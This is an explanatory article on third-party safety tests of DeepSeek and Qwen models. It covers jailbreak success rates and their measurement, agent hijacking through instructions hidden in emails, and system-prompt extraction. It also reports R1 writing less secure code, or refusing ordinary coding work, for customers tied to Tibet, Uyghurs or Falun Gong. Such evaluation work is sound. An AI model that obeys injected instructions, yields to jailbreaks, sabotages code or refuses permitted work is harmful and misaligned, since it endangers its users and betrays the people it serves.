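# Western safety evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models and how their developers responded

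## DeepSeek, Qwen, their testers and what a jailbreak test measures

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. Liang Wenfeng founded it in July 2023, and the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer owns and funds it. Qwen is a family of AI models from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company. Both developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download, run and modify. Since January 2025, Western security firms, academic groups and a US government testing center have reported that the safeguards on these models are easy to bypass. The strength of the evidence in each report depends on exactly what the tester tested and how.

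The wave of tests began with R1, which DeepSeek released on January 20, 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It was an obvious model to test because so many people took it up so quickly. A week after its release, DeepSeek's chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. R1 also came under the permissive MIT license, so any company could build it into a product. Downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing sites grew by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, according to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing unit of NIST, the US Commerce Department's standards agency.

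DeepSeek has replaced its models often since then. The dates below come from DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), the company's public record of updates.

| Version | Date | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | January 20, 2025 | The reasoning model that drew the first tests |
| R1-0528 | May 28, 2025 | An update of R1 |
| V3.1 | August 21, 2025 | One model with a "thinking" and a "non-thinking" mode |
| V4 Pro | April 24, 2026 | The larger of two V4 models, at first as a preview |
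| V4 Pro 0813 | August 13, 2026 | The general release of V4 Pro |
| V4.1 Flash | September 10, 2026 | The smallest model of a new design; DeepSeek updated it on October 17 |

DeepSeek sells access to its models through an API, an interface that lets other programs send requests to DeepSeek's servers. The same API name can refer to different models over time. "deepseek-reasoner" pointed to R1 in January 2025, R1-0528 in May, V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. If a tester reports that "DeepSeek" failed without giving a version or date, nobody can check the claim.

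### Who tests, and what they want to know

Red-teaming is testing a system by deliberately attacking it. A test is a third-party evaluation if someone other than the developer designs and runs it, even if the developer pays for it.

Security firms sell protection, and testing a famous new model lets them show customers what could go wrong if they build on it. A single alarming percentage does this effectively. The best-known example is Cisco's 100% attack success rate against R1, based on 50 harmful requests. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) cited that result and a red-teaming report from the vendor Enkrypt AI, then introduced its own benchmark to test DeepSeek's R1 and V3 in Chinese.

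Academic groups are more interested in causes and comparisons. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), for instance, found some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than V3, DeepSeek's ordinary chat model built on the same base, and raised the question of whether training a model to reason makes it less safe. CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones for the US government, under a White House directive, to assess what the spread of Chinese models means for US security.

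### One test, step by step

Developers use safety training to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and this training changes the model's weights. A jailbreak is a way of wording a request so that the model answers what it learned to refuse. A jailbreak test measures how often such wording works.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which concerns an open-weight model from another Chinese company, gives one of the clearer accounts of such a test. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks. It made each one plainly malicious, because many cybersecurity questions are innocent when a defender asks them. It first put the requests to the model unaltered to get a baseline, then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks and kept whichever worked best against that model. Other AI models graded whether each answer fully complied. CAISI also checked how much relevant detail the answers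 contained, since an answer can comply with a request and still contain nothing useful.

The headline figure from a test like this is the attack success rate: the share of harmful requests that the model answers under attack. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, write it as

ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

Here y is the harmful behavior the tester wants to elicit, xᵢ is one of N attempts to elicit it, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer, and c is the grader, which returns 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. With only 30 requests, one answer changes the rate by more than three percentage points.

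HarmBench is a public set of 510 harmful behaviors, 400 in text and 110 involving images, with a standard procedure for testing models on them. Mazeika and colleagues based the set on the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI. It covers cybercrime, weapons, harassment, misinformation and copyright infringement.

A related test measures vulnerability to agent hijacking. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in material it reads, so that it acts for the attacker instead of its user. Testers plant such instructions in a simulated inbox or document and count how often the agent obeys them.

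### What moves the number

Many test sets contain requests that are not very harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 supposedly forbidden requests from an earlier study and found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that only one of the ten requests under "political activities" clearly broke OpenAI's policy. HarmBench also includes requests with realistic context, which *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) notes substantially raises success rates.

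DeepSeek has made a similar complaint in its own defense. In a safety appendix to its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company reported that R1 without any added filter gave safe answers to only 35% of HarmBench. It pointed to copyright, noting that R1 supplies the lyrics of a famous song when asked. That is a fair point, but copyright items make up only a quarter of HarmBench's text requests. If DeepSeek used the standard mix, they can explain at most 25 of the 65 percentage points that R1 lost.

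An attack's measured success rate depends heavily on which attack the testers use. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of agents running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an American model that was then among the most resistant. The strongest existing hijacking attack worked 11% of the time, while a new one that testers had developed against that model worked 81% of the time. A low rate may therefore only mean that testers haven't tried very hard to find an attack that works.

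Repeating an attack has a similar effect. In the same experiments, going from 1 to 25 attempts per attack raised the average success rate on five tasks from 57% to 80%. If a request succeeds with probability p on one try, it succeeds at least once in K tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 1% and K = 392, that comes to 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because one well-known study collected that many answers per request for its own method, which scored 89%, but only one per request for a rival method, which scored 31%. Those two scores therefore don't show that the first method is better.

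Results also depend on the grader that decides whether a jailbreak succeeded. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that the graders then in use significantly overstated success compared with human judgment, partly because jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make the model less capable. CAISI saw something similar in GLM-5.2, whose answers to malicious cyber requests tended to contain less relevant detail under the best jailbreak. Newer graders do better, though unevenly. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of them with human labels. On a set of difficult answers, the best grader wrongly flagged 3.9% of the failed attacks as successes. Of the jailbreaks that the JailbreakBench project's grader counted as successes, more than a third were failures according to the human labelers.

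Grader error would be a smaller worry if it affected all models equally. It need not. Let α be the true success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the grader catches and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Take two models that each give in to exactly half of the requests. If the grader catches 90% of successes and miscounts 30% of failures on one model, it reports 60%. If the corresponding figures on the other model are 76% and 16%, it reports 46%. The grader is right four times out of five on both, and a 14-point gap has appeared between two equally safe models.

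Jailbreak tests seem to be more reliable for ranking models than for measuring how often each one fails. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) applied two graders to 79 models. One grader was consistently more permissive, but the two ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.87. So a finding that R1 did far worse than its rivals is more trustworthy than any particular percentage reported for it.

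DeepSeek's own figures provide a baseline. For its appendix, written after April 2025, the company asked several models 1,120 risky questions in Chinese and English, first directly and then combined with jailbreaks from a set of 2,232. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the answers.

| Model | Unsafe answers, asked directly | Unsafe answers, under jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, no filter | 25.2% | 85.9% |
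| DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, no filter | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek's filter | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (72B) | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

Unfiltered R1 does only slightly worse than GPT-4o when asked directly, but the gap is 55 points under jailbreak attacks. A tester who reports only one of these results can make R1 look either ordinary or alarming.

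### Testing the weights and testing the service

The table also has two rows for R1, which differ by more than 80 points under jailbreak. Both use the same weights, but one has a guardrail, a filter or instruction added by whoever serves the model. Downloaded weights do not include it.

According to DeepSeek, its filter compares the user's message with a list of risky keywords after each round of conversation. If there is a match, the filter sends the conversation to V3 with a set of safety rules and uses V3's output to decide whether to retract the conversation. Conversations without a match never go to V3, so what the filter can catch depends on the list. With the filter in place, 87.3% of responses to the jailbreak questions were outright rejections. DeepSeek advised developers who deploy R1 to build something similar.

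The right row to use depends on whose risk is at issue. A company that downloads R1 and adds no filter faces something like the 85.9%. A user of DeepSeek's own chatbot faces something like the 4.3%, if the measurement by DeepSeek, an interested party, is sound. Comparisons are misleading when a tester uses the unfiltered row for one model and the filtered row for another. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found that R1 gave ten times as many unsafe answers as OpenAI's o3-mini, but added that OpenAI's policy filter may have played an important part in protecting o3-mini. To the extent that it did, the study compared R1 alone with o3-mini plus a filter.

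In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI deliberately ran the Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, on its own servers with no added safeguards, and tested the American models with their makers' safeguards switched on. CAISI reasons that this matches how people would use each model in practice, since anyone who hosts an open-weight model decides which safeguards to add. It also warned that tests through DeepSeek's own API "may lead to different results." TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek also used locally run weights. Testing this way is defensible, but the resulting gap reflects how the models were deployed as well as the models themselves.

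On November 13, 2026, DeepSeek gave API customers an optional setting that reviews the model's inputs and outputs, a function its app already had. A test of the app and a test of the API with that setting off may now give different results on the same day.

### What would count as a response

A developer who learns of a bad result can acknowledge it, rebut it, fix the problem without announcing it, or stay silent.

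An acknowledgement is a dated statement by the developer, in a paper, a change log or a reply to the tester, that the weakness exists. Some acknowledgements are more specific than others, and a developer can concede that open-weight models are easier to jailbreak without conceding that a particular test was right. A rebuttal is also on record, and it must address the finding itself, for example by disputing the requests, the grader or the configuration. A general assurance that the company takes safety seriously is neither an acknowledgement nor a rebuttal.

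An unannounced fix is a change that removes a reported problem without the developer saying that the problem existed. To show one, evaluators have to test the versions before and after the change with the same requests, attack and grader, find a clear drop in the attack's success rate, and find no notice of the fix. DeepSeek's change log, the natural place for such a notice, lists no jailbreak fixes. DeepSeek does sometimes acknowledge other faults there. In September 2025, for example, it said that an update addressed users' reports of answers that mixed Chinese and English.

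Open weights let testers compare a model before and after a change, because old versions stay available. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide from vLLM, a project that makes software for running models, lists both the September and the October weights. A hosted service offers no such archive, and its operator can change a filter at any time, so testers can make the comparison only if they kept dated results from before the change.

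Even a clear drop doesn't prove that the developer deliberately fixed the problem. The new version may resist last year's jailbreaks but still be vulnerable to this year's, as happened with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and hijacking. General retraining may have changed its behavior as a side effect. Or the model may detect that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave better than it otherwise would.

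Silence is the hardest of the four to establish, since the only evidence is finding no statement where one ought to be. The case is much stronger if the tester practiced coordinated disclosure, which means telling the developer privately about a flaw and allowing time for a fix before publishing, because there is then a date on which the developer knew. Without that date, a company that said nothing may have ignored the report or never read it.

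## The case that the models are unsafe: tests by security firms

In the last week of January 2025, five security firms published tests of R1: KELA, HiddenLayer, Palo Alto Networks, Enkrypt AI and Cisco. All five obtained material that a model with working safeguards should refuse to produce. That alone means little, because testers manage to jailbreak nearly every model they try. Tangermann, in *DeepSeek Failed Every Single Security Test, Researchers Found*, reprints a remark by Alex Polyakov, who runs another security firm, Adversa AI, that "every model can be broken" and that only the effort varies. The firms' strongest argument against DeepSeek is that R1 took very little effort to break.

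### Jailbreaks that were two years old

*DeepSeek R1 Exposed* (January 27, 2025), by the cyber-intelligence firm KELA, reports that R1 was vulnerable to a jailbreak OpenAI had long since addressed. The jailbreak had circulated shortly after ChatGPT came out, and its original wording no longer worked on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. When KELA tried it on R1, the model wrote a program for stealing credit card data from web browsers. With other jailbreaks, some old and some newer, KELA also obtained instructions for making explosives and toxins.

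KELA ran at least some of its requests through DeepSeek's own chatbot, using its search and reasoning features. The results therefore apply to the public service as it was in January, as well as to the downloadable weights. DeepSeek later reported that its filter cut successful jailbreaks of R1 to about 4%. Either the filter was weaker then or KELA's requests got past it.

KELA also objected that R1 displayed its reasoning to the user, while OpenAI's o1-preview hid it. An attacker who can read the reasoning has a better chance of working out which wording will get past a refusal. KELA's testers also asked for private details of senior OpenAI employees. GPT-4o refused, while DeepSeek's chatbot produced a table of email addresses, phone numbers and salaries. KELA counted this as a breach of privacy, but added that the details appeared to be false. That makes this complaint less convincing,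 because invented details are a reason to distrust the chatbot but don't expose anyone's private information.

HiddenLayer, an AI security firm, published its results three days later. In *DeepSh\*t*, Martin, Stangl and colleagues (2025) wrote that models in general had become much more robust over the previous year, and that they were surprised to see old jailbreaks work so well. One successful jailbreak was about two years old, and most newer models resisted it. The team recommended against using R1 in a live product yet, even on the user's own servers.

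Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, tested DeepSeek with attacks spread over several messages. *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek* describes how the researchers used three techniques, two of which they had recently made public, in seven scenarios ranging from phishing emails to incendiary devices and illegal drugs. They reported that all three techniques worked and that the attacks needed little or no expertise.

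The details are more favorable to DeepSeek than the summary is. The model refused when the researchers asked outright for a phishing email. Its first answer to one of the jailbreaks was an overview too general to build anything from, and it gave harmful detail only after further prompting. So the model had some safety training, but jailbreaks and further prompting overcame it.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to R1, because Unit 42 tested a "distilled" model, one of several that DeepSeek made by training existing Llama and Qwen models on R1's outputs. Meta or Alibaba built the original model, so its safeguards may come as much from that company as from DeepSeek. Unit 42 wrote that it had no reason to expect the web-hosted versions to respond differently, but DeepSeek's filter, which runs only on the hosted service, is a reason to expect a difference.

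### Cisco's test of six models

None of these three firms gave a success rate, so it is hard to know whether R1 fails often or only in the examples they chose to publish. Cisco did give one. Its team came from Robust Intelligence, an AI security company Cisco had bought the year before, and worked with researchers at the University of Pennsylvania.

The team drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench. For each request, an automated program searched for a wording that would make the model comply. Software then screened the answers for refusals, and people helped verify the jailbreaks. The researchers ran the models at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next word, so that others could reproduce the results. They said the assessment cost less than $50.

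A request counted against a model if the program found any jailbreak for it, so the rates below would normally be higher than the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

| Model | Developer | Requests jailbroken, out of 50 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek | 50 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 48 | 96% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 43 | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 32 | 64% |
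| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 18 | 36% |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 13 | 26% |

Cisco published the comparison as a chart, and the press did not always copy it correctly. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* names the six models and gives the range. The figure for Claude comes from Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*, and the one for Gemini from HackSignal's *DeepSeek AI Model Shows Critical Security Flaws in Cisco Testing*. That leaves 86% for GPT-4o, although TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* attributes that figure to a nonexistent model, "GPT 1.5 Pro."

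The most telling comparison in the table is between R1 and o1-preview, because both are reasoning models and DeepSeek had presented R1 as a match for OpenAI's o1 at a fraction of the price. The same automated attack found a jailbreak for all 50 requests on R1 but failed on 37 of them with o1-preview.

The table gives much less support to the idea that R1 was uniquely vulnerable. CX Today pointed out that R1 did not do considerably worse than Llama or GPT-4o, and R1 and Llama differed by only two requests, too few to rank them. Cisco wrote that R1's result "contrasts starkly with other leading models." That is true of o1-preview and Claude, but it is hard to see how it could be true of Meta's Llama, which resisted only two of the 50 requests.

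DeepSeek had reportedly trained R1 for about $6 million, and Cisco also suggested that its cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms." Cisco named three methods: reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results; chain-of-thought self-evaluation, in which the model checks its own reasoning; and distillation.

Cisco's test was not designed to support the suggestion that DeepSeek's training methods weakened R1's safeguards. A tester would have to compare models that differ in training method and little else, and these six differ in almost everything. The results don't fit the suggestion very well either. The model that resisted best, o1-preview, also reasons step by step, and Llama, which does not, did almost as badly as R1. Distillation is an odd method to include, since by Cisco's own account DeepSeek used it to make smaller models out of the large one.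 A simpler explanation, that DeepSeek did little safety training, may well be right, but Cisco's 50 requests cannot distinguish it from the alternatives.

A later Cisco study tested eight open-weight models, including DeepSeek V3.1 and one of Alibaba's Qwen models, with attacks spread over several messages. Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco* reports success rates from 25.86% for a small Google model to 92.78% for a model from the French company Mistral. Cisco concluded that open-weight models in general fail to maintain their safeguards over long conversations.

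In 2026 Cisco tested 15 closed models from Western companies. Single-message attacks succeeded 2.19% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74% of the time against GPT-5.4. Attacks over several messages succeeded 11.16% and 24.68% of the time against those models, and 88.30% of the time against the worst model in the group. The methods differ from those of January 2025, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. But low failure rates are evidently achievable, at least against single-message attacks. This helps the firms' case, because a developer whose model fails every time can't argue that the problem is insoluble.

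### Which kinds of harm

HarmBench groups many kinds of harm together. Enkrypt AI's *Red Teaming Report* (2025) separated them, and compared R1 with GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model. Enkrypt AI reported R1's results as percentages and the other models' results mostly as multiples, such as "11x". Dividing R1's percentages by these multiples gives approximate rates for the other models.

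| Type of output | R1 | GPT-4o | o1 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 83% | similar to R1 | similar to R1 | about 28% |
| Insecure or malicious code | 78% | about 62% | about 17% | about 31% |
| Harmful (crime, weapons, drugs and so on) | 45% | about 18% | about 4% | about 8% |
| Chemical, biological or cyber weapons | 13% | about 7% | about 4% | about 4% |
| Toxic language | 6.68% | about 1.5% | about 2.7% | almost none |

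R1 does worst, or ties for worst, in every row. This consistency is the strongest part of Enkrypt AI's evidence, because the choice of requests could more easily explain one bad category than five.

In Enkrypt AI's (2025) tests, how much worse R1 performed depended on the comparison model and the type of risk. The company announced the results under the headline that R1 was 11 times more likely than o1 to generate harmful content. Against GPT-4o, the multiple was 2.5 for harmful content and only 1.25 for insecure code. Enkrypt AI also announced that R1 was three times as biased as Claude 3 Opus, but left out the full report's statement that R1's bias was similar to that of GPT-4o and o1.

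The 13% in the weapons row also needs careful reading, because it does not separate explanations of how a poison damages cells from explanations of how to make it. Enkrypt AI's announcement called R1's explanation of how mustard gas acts on DNA "a clear biosecurity threat," but knowing how the gas acts is very different from knowing how to make it.

A sixth firm, AppSOC, followed in February with a much larger set of tests. It ran 6,400 tests on a version of R1, according to ITPro Today's *DeepSeek AI Fails Multiple Security Tests, Raising Red Flag for Businesses* (2025). HotHardware's *DeepSeek Test Exposes A Nightmare Of Security And Harmful Content Flaws* reports failure rates of 91% for jailbreaks, 93% for requests to write malware and 86% for prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into the text a model processes.

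Set side by side, the five January tests differ a good deal in what they can support.

| Tester | What it tested | Result | Comparison models |
|---|---|---|---|
| KELA | R1, partly through DeepSeek's chatbot | Examples, no rates | A few examples from OpenAI's models |
| HiddenLayer | R1 | Examples, no rates | None |
| Unit 42 | A distilled model | "High" bypass rates, no figures | None |
| Cisco | R1 | 100% | Five |
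| Enkrypt AI | R1 | 6.68% to 83%, by type of output | Three |

All five agree that people could get past R1's safeguards with methods that were already public or easy to automate, and all five advised businesses to be careful. HiddenLayer and Unit 42 tested no other developers' models for comparison, so HiddenLayer's statement that R1 is "less secure than other modern LLMs" rests on the team's general knowledge, which may be sound but which readers can't check. The claim that R1 was worse than its rivals depends mainly on tests by Cisco and Enkrypt AI, which both found a large gap between R1 and o1 and a smaller one between R1 and GPT-4o.

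### Insecure code without any jailbreak

CrowdStrike, a large American security company, looked for a problem that could hurt an ordinary user making an innocent request, whereas in every test so far somebody set out to misuse the model. It published *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* on November 20, 2025, ten months after R1's release.

The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks across ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. In the background instructions that precede a user's request, they told the model who the code was for, such as a financial institution or an industrial control system, located in places such as the United States, Taiwan or Tibet. They tried 121 descriptions, including one with no customer, and sent each combination of task and description five times, for a total of 30,250 requests to each model. The descriptions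 were irrelevant to the tasks, so they should not have affected the quality of the code.

Another AI model scored each program for security on a scale from 1 to 5. A human checked 85 of the scores, and on that sample the grader identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. CrowdStrike ran the full R1 from downloaded weights, so no filter on DeepSeek's servers could have affected the results.

When no customer was mentioned, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time, which CrowdStrike considered a good result. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike called this an increase of almost 50%, but the relative increase is 43%, or about eight percentage points. R1 wrote 250 programs for each description, so the difference is roughly 20 extra flawed programs.

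Twenty programs out of 250 is a modest number, and a few of the 121 descriptions would stand out by chance. The pattern of the effect is better evidence, since mentions of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, and of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority there, also led to significantly less secure code. The grader's errors are about as large as the gap, but they could have produced it only if they affected the programs written for these customers more than the others.

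In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 to build a complete website for a Uyghur community group. The site worked but didn't check who was logging in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. The researchers repeated the request several times and always found severe flaws. Requests for a football fan club's site also produced flaws, but much milder ones.

R1 also refused outright to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. Its visible reasoning often contained a full plan for the task, but its final answer was a one-line refusal. Because no outside filter was running, CrowdStrike concluded that this behavior must be in the weights, which means that a company that downloads R1 gets it too.

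CrowdStrike said it lacked the information to determine why the code got worse, but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. Its preferred guess is emergent misalignment, in which training a model toward one narrow behavior changes how it behaves in unrelated areas. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values." If DeepSeek trained R1 to follow them, the model may have learned to associate certain names with something bad, and its work for those customers may have suffered as a side effect. The study did not test this explanation, but its finding that the code got worse does not depend on it. CrowdStrike added that the trigger words do not produce bad code every time, and that models from other countries may have triggers too.

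### Amodei's remark on bioweapons

The most serious early claim about DeepSeek came from a competitor, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude. Anthropic tests whether models can produce information about biological weapons that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks. In an interview published on February 5, 2025, Amodei said that DeepSeek's model did worse on these tests than basically any other Anthropic had tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever against generating this information" (Schneider, 2025, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*).

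Amodei added, "I don't think today's models are literally dangerous in this way." He thought they might become so later that year or the next, and he advised DeepSeek to take the matter seriously before then. He did not name the version that Anthropic had tested, and he gave no figures.

Seven months later, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave some figures in written answers to follow-up questions from a US House committee he had testified before. Clark (2025), in *Questions for the Record*, reported a test of R1-0528, the May update to R1, on 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons that specialists had rated as concerning. R1-0528 refused four of them, while two models from Anthropic's Claude 4 series refused 13 and 12. For the original R1, Clark wrote only that it rarely refused questions on dangerous national security topics.

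Anthropic's own figures also show a large gap, but the Claude models still answered about half of these 24 questions. One of the representatives had told Clark that American models like Claude "consistently refuse those same requests." Clark also said that the R1 models did not have capabilities that would create materially new national security risks.

That is why the result could alarm Amodei even though he did not think the current models were dangerous. Refusals protect the public only if a model could otherwise give dangerous help, and Anthropic's assessment was that DeepSeek's models could not do so in early 2025. Amodei's worry was that DeepSeek would go on releasing stronger models that were just as unlikely to refuse.

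### Why a refusal rate matters to a business

The security firms think companies that deploy a chatbot should care about refusal rates, even though most of these companies are not worried that their customers will ask it about biological weapons.

A company that deploys a chatbot may tell it to discuss only the company's products, keep its instructions confidential and leave customer records alone. If strangers can talk a model out of its developer's rules, they can probably talk it out of the company's as well. HiddenLayer's automated tests of R1 support this. Martin and colleagues got the model to reveal its background instructions, abandon its assigned task and leak personal data. They also found ordinary questions that sent R1's reasoning into a loop until the system timed out. The company pays for that computing time, so an attacker could deliberately run up its bill.

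The firms also warned about liability. DJ Sampath, a Cisco vice president quoted by Tangermann, said that jailbreaks start to matter when companies build models into important systems, where the consequences increase "liability" and "business risk." Enkrypt AI warned that biased output could break American laws on lending, housing and health care, as well as the EU's AI Act. This is a real concern for a bank or an employer, but by Enkrypt AI's own figures it applies about as much to GPT-4o.

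Unit 42 was concerned about employees using outside chatbots without permission, and advised companies to monitor this. CrowdStrike cited a survey in which up to 90% of developers were using AI coding tools, often with access to valuable source code. It recommended that companies test a coding assistant in the setting where they will use it, because general benchmarks would not have revealed the problem with R1.

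Despite these results, Enkrypt AI thought R1 might suit narrow tasks if the operator added guardrails and monitoring. Cisco, which sells guardrails, urged companies to buy them from a third party. R1's lower price compared with OpenAI's o1 leaves money for these protections. When Martin and colleagues compared prices on January 29, DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens (word fragments) of R1's output, and OpenAI charged $60 for o1's.

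Such a business can use the refusal rate to estimate how many harmful answers its guardrail will have to catch. Suppose a filter catches 95% of harmful answers and attackers make 100 attempts like those in Cisco's test. With a model that complies every time, five harmful answers would get past the filter. With a model that complies 26 times, one or two would get past, provided that the filter and the model have different weaknesses. If the same attacks tend to defeat both, the more resistant model loses much of its advantage.

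## The case that the models endanger users and national security: US government tests

CAISI published *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* on September 30, 2025. It was the first comprehensive comparison of DeepSeek with leading American models by a government agency, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). The security firms had mostly tested whether R1 would help people who wanted to misuse it. CAISI tested that too, but it also looked at whether an attacker could take over an innocent user's AI agent and whether the model would give such users Chinese government propaganda.

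CAISI evaluated three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and others that CAISI had built privately with academic institutions and other federal agencies. Private benchmarks are harder to game because developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen, but outsiders can't inspect the questions either. CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from their downloaded weights, without the filter that DeepSeek adds to its own service. The weights of GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4 aren't public, so CAISI must have tested those three through an online service.

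### Hijacking an agent

Hijacking works because an agent receives both its user's request and a stranger's email as text, and has to distinguish its user's instructions from material it is only meant to read. If it mistakes text in the email for instructions from its user, the stranger can use whatever powers the user has given it. CAISI has warned that websites and code repositories can also carry hidden instructions.

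CAISI tested whether malicious instructions could hijack AI agents in a simulated environment. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and handed over users' login credentials. Agents built on R1-0528, which CAISI called DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the malicious instructions than agents built on the American frontier models.

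CAISI's announcement doesn't give the two rates behind this multiple. They could have been 12% and 1%, for example, or 96% and 8%. The American average can't have been much above 8%, since no rate can exceed 100%.

Press accounts of the full evaluation give rates for particular attacks, though for other DeepSeek models. TechRepublic reports that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, about nine times the 4% rate for the American models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, while the leading American model sent none. These figures suggest that the risk is high in absolute terms as well as relative to American models, and R1's 37% rate makes it unfit to handle anyone's email unsupervised.

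The American models are not safe either. If each email has an independent 4% chance of success, an attacker who sends 25 has about a 64% chance that at least one will work. At 37% per email, two emails give a 60% chance and three give 75%. On these figures, an attacker would have to send roughly ten times as many emails to an American model for a similar chance of success.

The American models' rates may also understate their vulnerability if the attacks were not tailored to each model, an effect CAISI's earlier tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed.

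Still, hijacking is probably the strongest part of the government's case. The victim has done nothing wrong, and DeepSeek's keyword filter probably wouldn't help much, because it checks the user's message, which is harmless in a hijacking. A company could protect itself in other ways, such as requiring a person to approve every email before the agent sends it, but that would make the agent less convenient.

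### The jailbreak test

When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The ratio is about 12, as it was in the separate hijacking test.

TechRepublic gives slightly different figures, 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models. R1-0528's 94% falls just outside the DeepSeek range, so the ranges must come from a different breakdown of the results. The gap is about the same size in both accounts.

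CAISI's announcement does not specify which American models the 8% figure covers. CAISI evaluated four in total, but it used GPT-5-mini for the cost comparison and may not have run every test on all four. Which models the figure covers matters because gpt-oss is the only one of the four that anyone can download and run without a company's filter.

DeepSeek's result had hardly changed since Cisco's test eight months earlier. Cisco's automated search had succeeded against R1 every time, and CAISI got the updated model to comply with 94% of requests using only a common jailbreaking technique. GPT-4o had failed on 86% of Cisco's requests, while the American models in CAISI's test averaged only 8%. The two tests used different methods, so their figures are not directly comparable. In January it was reasonable to reply that R1 was not much worse than GPT-4o, but that reply does not explain the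 gap CAISI found between DeepSeek and the American models.

A stronger reply is that CAISI tested R1-0528 without a filter. If DeepSeek's own figures for its filter are accurate, users of its app may have been about as well protected as users of the American services.

### How CAISI tested for Party narratives

The US government was already testing Chinese models for propaganda before CAISI published. In July, Profit (2025) reported on a memo describing tests by the State and Commerce Departments. They asked models including R1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 standardized questions in Chinese and English, and evaluated how closely the answers matched Beijing's talking points.

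CAISI's version used 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review. The model had to answer each one in its own words. CAISI prepared "narrative flags," the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) claims to look for in the answers, and its score for a model is the average percentage of these talking points that the model aligns with when asked a question. For N questions, this is

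score = (1/N) × Σ (aᵢ / tᵢ)

where tᵢ is the number of talking points for question i and aᵢ is the number that the model's answer supports. If a question has five talking points and the answer repeats one of them, the answer scores 20%.

CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives as the American models did. The underlying rates were low. According to TechRepublic, V3.1 echoed 5% of the narratives in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. A fourfold gap therefore fits V3.1's answers in Chinese, but the gap in English was closer to twofold.

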